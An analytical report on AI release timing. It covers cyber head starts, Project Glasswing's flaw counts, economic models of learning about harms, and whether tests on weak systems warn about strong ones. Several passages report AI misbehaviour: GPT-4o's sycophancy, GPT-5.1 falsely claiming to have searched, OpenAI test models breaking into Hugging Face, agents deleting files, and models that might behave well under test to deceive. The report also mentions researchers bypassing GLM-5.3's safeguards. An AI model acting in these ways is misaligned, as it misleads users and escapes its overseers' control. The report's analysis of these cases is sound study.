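Defenders can therefore expect a head start of roughly five to seven months, somewhat less than the one-year upper limit that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave for AI in general. Safeguards on an open model add little to this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with past experience, since safeguards on downloadable models have usually been easy to remove.

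Releasing a model can also shorten the lag directly. Anyone with access can collect a model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a process called distillation. If a follower would need ten months to catch up alone and distillation saves it three, a public release leaves defenders with seven. Restricting access makes distillation harder. But Mythos Preview was never generally available, and Z.ai still came close to matching it within five months. Z.ai may have learned from other companies' public models or relied on its own research, and we can't tell from the length of the lag how much each contributed.

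### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the largest test so far of giving defenders access first. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers would soon have similar models. It therefore started Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software.

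TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. On the day of the launch, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare.

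Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. In October it reorganised access into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. In November it released one new model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The order of access now depends on safeguards as well as on who has the model.

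Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic, one flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, could have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. This part of the work is the easiest to assess because the company publishes counts of the flaws.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined those counts in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, of which 7,349 were in its public ledger. Poireault (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 5,276 remained after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to the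 software's maintainers. It had not yet reported the other 193 to anyone. Between early September and early November, the ledger grew by 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

The count of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) says maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the flaws it reported, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Garrity used the smaller number, and that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Those unseen fixes could be numerous. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume, though not Mythos in particular. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells data on software flaws.

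### Finding faster than fixing

Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported remain unfixed. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws, 97 of them with known fixes. By 2 November it listed 5,087, with 629 fixed. The share with a fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month over that period, and maintainers fixed about 97. If Anthropic reported no more, maintainers would need almost four years at that rate to fix the rest.

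Some of the rest are not real flaws, so the true backlog is smaller. Anthropic sends many findings to outside security firms, which had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they reviewed. But it sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers, often because they asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports when Garrity wrote. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. Maintainers of other projects had already told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly, according to an article on longform.social.

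Finding a flaw makes no one safer until somebody confirms it, somebody writes a repair, and the people who run the software install it. AI has sped up the search far more than these later steps. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. AI can write repairs too, but when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models on six serious flaws in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the models seldom produced a complete repair that left the program's other behaviour unchanged. They often closed one route to the flaw and left another open. The researchers chose difficult flaws, so AI may do better on ordinary ones.

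An unfixed flaw also becomes more dangerous as other models improve. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different models increasingly find the same flaws. The company used to give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw. From January 2027 it will give them 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for hard-to-update software, such as that in critical infrastructure. If attackers are likely to find a flaw within a month or two anyway, keeping it secret for three months leaves users exposed without their knowledge. But publishing it after 30 days helps attackers if the maintainer hasn't finished the fix. The new deadline fits the shorter buffer but doesn't reduce R.

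So far attackers have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck could attribute 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and knew of attacks using two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but a successful head start would produce the same low number, because defenders would have fixed the most useful flaws before attackers found them.

The wider figures are more worrying. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the year's total of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Epoch AI notes that these totals leave out flaws that defenders have found but not yet disclosed.

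Attacks have also increased. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or bought access to closed ones from illicit resellers. The rise began around the time GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, but the timing doesn't show that the model caused it. By 6 October nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in an article that Blanco summarises.

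The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. If that is right, most victims needed to install existing updates and use the protections they already had, not get early access to Mythos. A longer buffer would have helped them only if they had used the time to do this.

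Hurrying can also do harm, because an operator that skips testing to save a week may cause the failure it was trying to prevent. In mid-November, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), found no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found.

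### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nobody can fix these weaknesses one program at a time. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

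The public advice to switch came slightly before the explanation. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a joint statement, dated 2 December, on moving to the newer standards. On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that the British agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use.

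Defenders are in a better position here than with most software flaws because they already have a replacement, so R is the time it takes to install the new standards everywhere. That can still be long, since cryptography is built into bank cards, cars and industrial equipment that owners rarely update. If open-weight models take six or seven months to catch up as well, they will be able to find the same weaknesses in June or July 2027. The two companies would have just finished switching by then, but many slower organisations would not have.

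The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

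*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, opposes slowing down. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies made them separately, which supports her argument. If a third group finds the weaknesses while American researchers are waiting, it will know more than the people trying to protect the internet. A pause makes more sense for work that turns a known weakness into a practical attack, because defenders who already have a replacement don't need to see the attack before they switch. Research into whether the replacements are sound should continue in either case.

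### Who gets protected

If defenders get access first, somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic chose its own partners, and the ones it named at the launch were mostly large American companies. Some compete with each other and with firms Anthropic did not invite. A government could choose instead, as the American government did when it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, but it would probably protect its own country first. The British agency learned about the cryptographic weaknesses from the US, and countries less friendly with the US may have learned about them only from the news.

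Small organisations usually wait longest. In the formula above, they have a large a because nobody invites them early, and a large R because they have few staff. They still benefit when a large supplier repairs a product they use. A village clinic that keeps its records with a cloud provider may get the repair overnight without doing anything. A clinic with its own old server has to install the repair itself, and attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw. Early access for the supplier can therefore make the second clinic less safe until it installs the repair.

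Anthropic has tried to reach smaller projects with free scans and free use of its models, but these offers are for software maintainers and security professionals. An advice line, or money for a regional hospital to hire a technician for six months, might protect more people than another invitation to use Mythos.

Secrecy also makes a company's statements harder to check. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners first had to keep their findings confidential and were allowed to publish them only later. For open-source software, Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a *hash* when it records a flaw, which is a short code computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, and nobody can check it until Anthropic publishes the description. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. This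 shows what Anthropic had written down and when, but not whether the flaw was serious or whether the company left anything out.

Toner limits the argument to people who misuse AI, and excludes the risk that developers lose control of it. Giving defenders access first offers much less protection against that risk. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests, before any outside defender could use them.

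## Whether harms can be learned about without deployment

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released them. Tests can therefore uncover a danger without deployment, though this one also caused some harm itself. Supporters and critics of early release disagree about how often tests can uncover dangers before release.

People learn nothing from delaying deployment if they can discover a harm only by using the technology at scale. But if they can learn about the harm through research, testing and the passage of time, a delay lets society do so without exposing everybody to it. Economists have modelled both cases, and their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

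### If time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The old and new technologies have qualities Q_O and Q_N, which grow at rates g_O and g_N, where g_N is larger. A sector produces Q_O with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

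The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. Society begins with a belief μ, the probability that there will be a disaster. If there is going to be one, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Each year without a disaster therefore makes society more optimistic, and its belief changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

With λ at 0.05, a belief of 20% falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40.

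A disaster causes damage of hQ_N a year in each sector that uses the new technology. Sectors then want to switch back, but each has a probability η of being stuck. If society discounts the future at a rate ρ, a sector should use the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gets now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster comes and the sector can't escape. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses over all future years, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

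At first the new technology is hardly better than the old one and the fear of disaster is greatest, so few or no sectors should switch. Adoption then speeds up because the expected loss is proportional to μ. The expected loss halves when μ falls from 2% to 1%, just as it does when μ falls from 20% to 10%. After each further stretch of years without a disaster, sectors with much larger potential damage can therefore switch.

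In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should usually adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. Damage grows with the technology's quality, so a stuck sector loses more. A short delay also sacrifices little of the technology's value, because so much of that value lies in the future. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assumed that the old technology grows by 2% a year, half of all sectors would be stuck, and a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. By the same equations, though, the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one, so with faster growth, adoption should start earlier but finish later.

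Those dates are illustrative because they depend on guesses, such as a 20% initial chance of disaster. But comparing them shows why good news about a technology's growth isn't automatically a reason to hurry. Private firms would hurry anyway because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where governments can't set those, a temporary ban in the sectors where the technology could do the most harm.

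The advice to wait depends on the assumption that λ is independent of use. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In their working paper, they conceded that early adoption might help people learn.

### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. The model has two periods, and society chooses a level of AI use between 0 and 1 in each (x₁ and x₂). Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period.

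If AI is harmful, society notices by the end of the first period with probability x₁. It learns nothing if nobody uses AI and learns the truth if everybody does. When no harm appears, its belief that AI is harmful falls from μ to μ(1 − x₁)/(1 − μx₁).

Suppose first that society can stop using AI whenever it likes, and that use looks worthwhile on average, so b is greater than μd. Without any learning, society would expect b − μd again in the second period. With probability μx₁ it discovers the harm, stops, and saves d − b. The total expected value is

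V = x₁(b − μd) + δ[b − μd + μx₁(d − b)].

Every term that contains x₁ is positive, so society should use AI fully at once. It gets the benefits sooner and finds out sooner.

A more pessimistic society, for which μd exceeds b, would not use AI at all if it couldn't learn. Even so, a full trial may be worth its expected loss. It costs μd − b now, and if AI proves harmless, which has probability 1 − μ, it brings b in the second period. The trial pays when

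μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

(Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.)

Now suppose that society can never use less than it did in the first period. Discovering the harm then saves d − b only on the share of use that society has not yet committed to, which is 1 − x₁:

V = x₁(b − μd) + δ[b − μd + μx₁(1 − x₁)(d − b)].

More early use makes a discovery likelier but leaves less to save. The product x₁(1 − x₁) is greatest at one half, so that is where learning alone would put x₁. The immediate benefit pushes it higher. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives

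x₁ = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)),

or full use if the formula gives more than 1.

Learning by waiting fits into the same setting. Let q be the chance that tests detect a harmful AI during the first period, whatever the level of use. When use is irreversible,

V = x₁(b − μd) + δ[b − μd + μq(1 − x₁)(d − b)].

Early use no longer helps find the harm, but it still reduces how much a discovery can save. Society should wait if δμq(d − b) is greater than b − μd.

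### The same technology under different assumptions

Suppose b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.3. A unit of use then yields 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average. Suppose also that tests detect a harmful AI half the time, so q = 0.5.

| How society learns | Can it stop later? | Best early use (x₁) | Expected value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Yes or no | 1 | 0.19 |
| By doing | Yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| By doing | No | 0.59 | 0.28 |
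| By waiting | Yes | 1 | 0.46 |
| By waiting | No | 0 | 0.36 |

The benefits, the damage and the probability of harm are the same in every row, but the best level of early use ranges from zero to the maximum. In the last row, a unit of early use gains 0.1 and loses 0.27 of the value of a later warning. Society should therefore wait unless the tests have less than about a 19% chance of detecting the harm.

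Irreversible learning by doing makes an optimistic society more cautious and can make a pessimistic one more willing to try AI. At a 30% chance of harm, society would use AI fully if it couldn't learn, but should limit x₁ to 0.59 if it can. At 35%, it would not use AI at all without learning, but with learning, a trial with x₁ at 0.46 is worthwhile. Above about 37.5%, even a trial is not worthwhile.

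Gans's model therefore strongly supports early deployment only where society can stop it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary, makes the same qualification and recommends looking for reliable ways to learn about harms in the laboratory when a rollout can't be undone. It also argues that such methods will often be unavailable, because misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess before AI is on the market.

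In practice, people learn from use and tests at the same time. If each can independently reveal the harm in the irreversible example, the best x₁ is about 0.19. Some early use is worthwhile, but far less of it than when people can learn only from use.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, combines the two kinds of learning in a more general model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. Greater scale and more time each bring information, and some information requires both, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years.

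A regulator wants to steer the company, but the company may know more than the regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it keeps a disproportionate share of the gains.

The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it controlled deployment and had only its own information. The company may stay below the cap but not exceed it. For example, a regulator might allow a medical chatbot 10,000 users for six months, then a million if no harm has appeared, or no more than 10,000 if some has.

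Their Theorem 1 shows that no other rule has a better worst case. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't improve on its own plan. If the company knows more, it may stay below the cap. Since it likes risk more than society does, it will hold back only when society would want it to. Its private knowledge can then make the outcome better than under the regulator's plan, but not worse.

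Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A regulator might announce a tax and later prefer to drop it because the company has scaled up or new facts have come in. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that keeps the guarantee of Theorem 1 and that the regulator never has a clear reason to replace. This matters for AI because companies that expect the regulator to drop a rule will plan for that. Amodei's proposed waiting periods are a simpler kind of speed limit, because their length does not depend on what people learn while they wait.

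In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology turn into a good one as people develop defences or laws. They assume that this is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology is widely used. For example, if researchers have a 20% chance each year of finding a remedy while few people use a technology, and a 5% chance once it is in wide use, their chances of having found one after three years are 49% and 14%. In this extension, waiting both informs people and gives them time to remove the harm, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule.

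Remedies also change how much society gains from learning. In Gans's reversible example, learning from full early use adds 0.54 to the expected value. If society could cut the damage from 3 to 2, this learning would add only 0.27, because a discovery would prevent less harm. Investment in defences can therefore partly replace learning by doing.

The speed limit is harder to apply than it appears from the theorems. To calculate it, the regulator has to know what the good and bad outcomes are worth. The model also contains only one company, so no rival at home or abroad can take its place. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would enforce it. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they thought the pause proposed in 2023 had been premature, because more powerful AI had not done significant harm and continued scaling had taught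 people a great deal.

### If the harm removes the chance to respond

In each of these models, society can still make decisions after it discovers the harm, though some of the damage may be irreversible. A harm such as an engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody can shut down, might leave society unable to do so.

Gans's reversible case shows what difference this makes. Suppose that when the harm appears, society can't simply stop, and instead suffers a further loss K in the second period. Compared with never using the technology, full early use now pays only if

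μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb + δK).

With the earlier numbers and no further loss, society should accept up to a 49% chance that AI is harmful. If the further loss, K, is 100, equal to 100 periods of full benefits, society should accept at most a 2% chance.

If the possible harm is a catastrophe, a 30% chance of it is far too high, and deploying the system is no way to reduce that chance, because people would discover the harm only when it happened. Testing could reduce it. If each period of testing has an even chance of finding the harm if it exists, and five periods find nothing, the probability falls from 30% to below 2%. A safety case for such a system therefore has to be based on laboratory work, or on experience with weaker systems that would fail in a similar way.

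Gans doesn't claim otherwise. In the draft, he links fears of catastrophe mostly to future artificial general intelligence, and *Economic Policy*'s summary says the argument for waiting concerns "non-existential risks". Anyone who cites the model to support releasing every new AI system early is applying it outside its range.

### What tests caught and what they missed

Developers have found some of the gravest dangers before release, such as the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra. These dangers are well suited to testing because the tester knows what to look for, and a program that exploits a flaw either works or doesn't. It is much harder to test how millions of people will react to a chatbot's manner.

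OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of that kind. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all will have used the faulty version.

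OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

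The case supports learning by doing, since a few days of general use exposed a fault that formal tests had missed. But a better test could probably have caught it. OpenAI's guidelines already prohibited flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk, but none of its release tests measured flattery until after the incident. The small trial also shows that people learn little from use if they measure the wrong thing. Users tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures approval will rate a flattering model highly, however many people take part.

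OpenAI learned from deployment how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which tests of the model alone would not have shown. The company wrote that it had seen less of this a year earlier.

Developers have since found a way to learn from use without exposing anyone to the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model checks the replies for misbehaviour. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to study four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

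*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's forecasts of how often a fault would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, for example, OpenAI might have predicted 15. Where the rate of a fault changed substantially and a comparison was possible, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct in 7.

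The method would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and told the user it had done a search. But the method underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do this by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

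Simulation weakens the argument that each new model needs an early release, but it still relies on conversations from earlier releases. A company that had never deployed a model could use public conversations instead, with some loss of accuracy. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

The method also misses rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. But if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, about 50 of them will encounter it every week. To find such faults before users do, developers have to run tests designed to provoke them.

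Most of the evidence from use goes to the developer, whereas in the economists' models society as a whole learns from it. OpenAI acknowledges in a blog post that real conversations are private, so outside researchers generally can't see the most informative evidence about how frontier models behave. Regulators and schools may have to rely on what users choose to say in public.

### What users report

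In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, looked for users' complaints about AI in 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 communities on the discussion site Reddit. A language model picked out 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or distress about it, summarised them, grouped the complaints into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and assigned each post to the ones that fitted.

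The researchers checked each stage by hand on a small sample. Of 50 posts the model selected, 35 were about harm from AI, as was one of 50 it rejected. If the first rate holds throughout, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about harm from AI, though the later sorting may have removed some of them. Many of the rest describe minor harms. The largest category was user frustration, with 45% of posts, followed by false or inaccurate answers with 16% and psychological distress with 14%. A post could belong to several categories.

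Some of the complaints would have been hard to discover in a laboratory. Employees wrote that managers who did not understand AI's limits had ordered them to use it and left them to correct its mistakes. One user found that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory. Reports of agents that acted without permission or exposed private data rose steeply in early 2026, when companies released agents that could operate people's computers.

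Rowe and colleagues also compared their categories with an expert list of 24 AI risks compiled at MIT. The categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered 8 and missed 3. This suggests that experts had already foreseen most of the broad types of harm that users describe, although the experts could also draw on earlier deployments. Users' accounts added details, such as which groups of workers were affected and how. The missed risks included the concentration of power, which individuals rarely notice in their own lives.

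The posts are a poor guide to how common each harm is, because Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more often American than the public, and the researchers did not verify the stories. The study also does not show that faster release would have been better. It found complaints within days of a product change, which is useful whether products change often or rarely, and the researchers write that their work should not be read as support for "ever-faster deployment".

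### Which harms people can reverse

OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, but it could not take back the advice that the faulty version had given. Someone who had sent an angry resignation letter at its suggestion might still be out of a job. The damage from a system may therefore remain after society stops using it.

Withdrawing a system can cause harm as well. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users wrote about losing a companion. The company brought the model back for a while and retired it permanently in February 2026, when such posts surged again. Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 posts about such grief. Gans's reversible case assumes that a system can be withdrawn without loss, which becomes less true as people grow attached to it.

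The table is a rough judgement of how far people could reverse some of the harms in this debate.

| Harm | Can people stop the use? | Can they repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters users or gives bad advice | Yes, within days if the developer hosts it | Mostly, but not what users did on its advice |
| An agent deletes files or leaks private data | Yes | They can restore files from backups, but can't make leaked data private again |
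| Pupils learn less because AI does their work | Only slowly | Partly, with years of extra teaching |
| Firms stop training junior staff | Only slowly | Partly, but the missing years of experience are lost |
| Criminals hack with an open-weight model | No | They can repair systems, but can't undo thefts |
| Someone uses AI to start a pandemic | Too late to matter | No |

Releasing a hosted model early makes the most sense for harms like those in the first two rows. Waiting for use to reveal the danger makes no sense for the harms in the last row. An open-weight release belongs with the irreversible cases, whatever the type of harm.

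Schools are a harder case. Acemoglu and Lensman cite language models in secondary education as something society might be unable to roll back, while Gans uses education as an example of what laboratories can't assess. If both are right, this is the irreversible learning-by-doing case, and society should adopt partially. But Gans's model probably understates the chance that a small trial would find a harm, because it ties that chance to the share of people who use the technology. In a careful trial, one school in 20 might use AI tutors while researchers compare its pupils with similar pupils elsewhere. If that trial had an 80% chance of detecting a harm, the expected value in the irreversible example would be 0.51, compared with 0.28 for the best untargeted rollout.

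A trial of that size would still miss effects that appear only when everyone has the technology. It could show whether pupils learn less algebra, but not whether employers stop trusting school grades. Gans notes that laboratory studies have the same weakness, since they reveal a technology's direct effects more easily than a whole society's adjustments to it.

Stopping also requires an alternative. Gans recommends public funding for varied AI designs, so that a safer one exists if the dominant design proves harmful. He points to nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor more than safety did. Collingridge's advice to keep several options open applies to the users of AI too. A school can drop a faulty AI marking system within a term if it still employs examiners, but may have to keep the system for years if it has dismissed them.

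## Whether warnings come in time and apply to stronger systems

People can test only the AI systems they have, and the systems they fear most don't exist yet. Anyone who wants to learn from experience therefore has to assume that experience with weak AI systems will prepare them for strong ones. OpenAI's case for releasing models in steps and Amodei's plan to study current models during a slowdown both rely on this assumption.

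The assumption can fail in two ways. First, the warning may never come, because weaker systems don't show the fault or because nobody recognises it when they do. People then see the danger only when it arrives, so the response window is zero. Second, the warning may come, but its lesson may not apply to the stronger system. People then use the window to build the wrong defence, so the preparation time R is as long as before.

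### How trial and error breaks down

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this method works for AI, we will probably survive, because people can usually fix the problems they see. He concludes that safety research should concentrate on cases where the method fails.

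Many people in the field already worry about two ways warnings could fail. AI capability might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first attempt, or a system might behave well during tests to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks that some failures of a more ordinary kind would happen more reliably than these.

One is that people hide problems instead of solving them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors, but they also let the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same effect, because raters reward answers that look good to them. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and its raters can spot 80 of them. If training removes 75 of those 80, the raters see only five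 and think the work is nearly done, but 25 remain, and the share the raters can spot has fallen from four in five to one in five.

People may also not know what to ask. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can run in a garage. The design works, and the inventor shares the plans without asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not reveal this danger. A wise adviser might warn the inventor, but Wentworth doubts that people could always recognise good advice. For example, a medieval lord sees an enemy mixing a strange powder, and one adviser says it will explode while another says it lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge who is right, and trying the recipe is dangerous.

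Other harms appear too slowly for a short test to reveal. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but showing what the lead did to people would have taken a large test lasting decades. Some goals are also hard to measure. Wentworth uses Christiano's example that trial and error can show which arguments will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

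These failures support different policies. The case of leaded petrol favours keeping exposure small while time passes, as in the economists' models of learning by waiting. For the lord, waiting helps only if he uses the time to study chemistry.

Trial and error also seldom fails completely. Developers have trained chatbots with human ratings for years, and users still noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Wentworth could answer that nobody can count the faults that users like. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and gradually improve it until it accepts correction fully. It still calls trying to build a superintelligence this way reckless and likely to fail.

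### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares think no amount of testing can close the gap between conditions before and after an AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist correction. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers have to align the AI before that point and that the alignment must still hold afterwards. Developers can run their tests only beforehand, but the real test comes afterwards, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

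Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. You could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching and could throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

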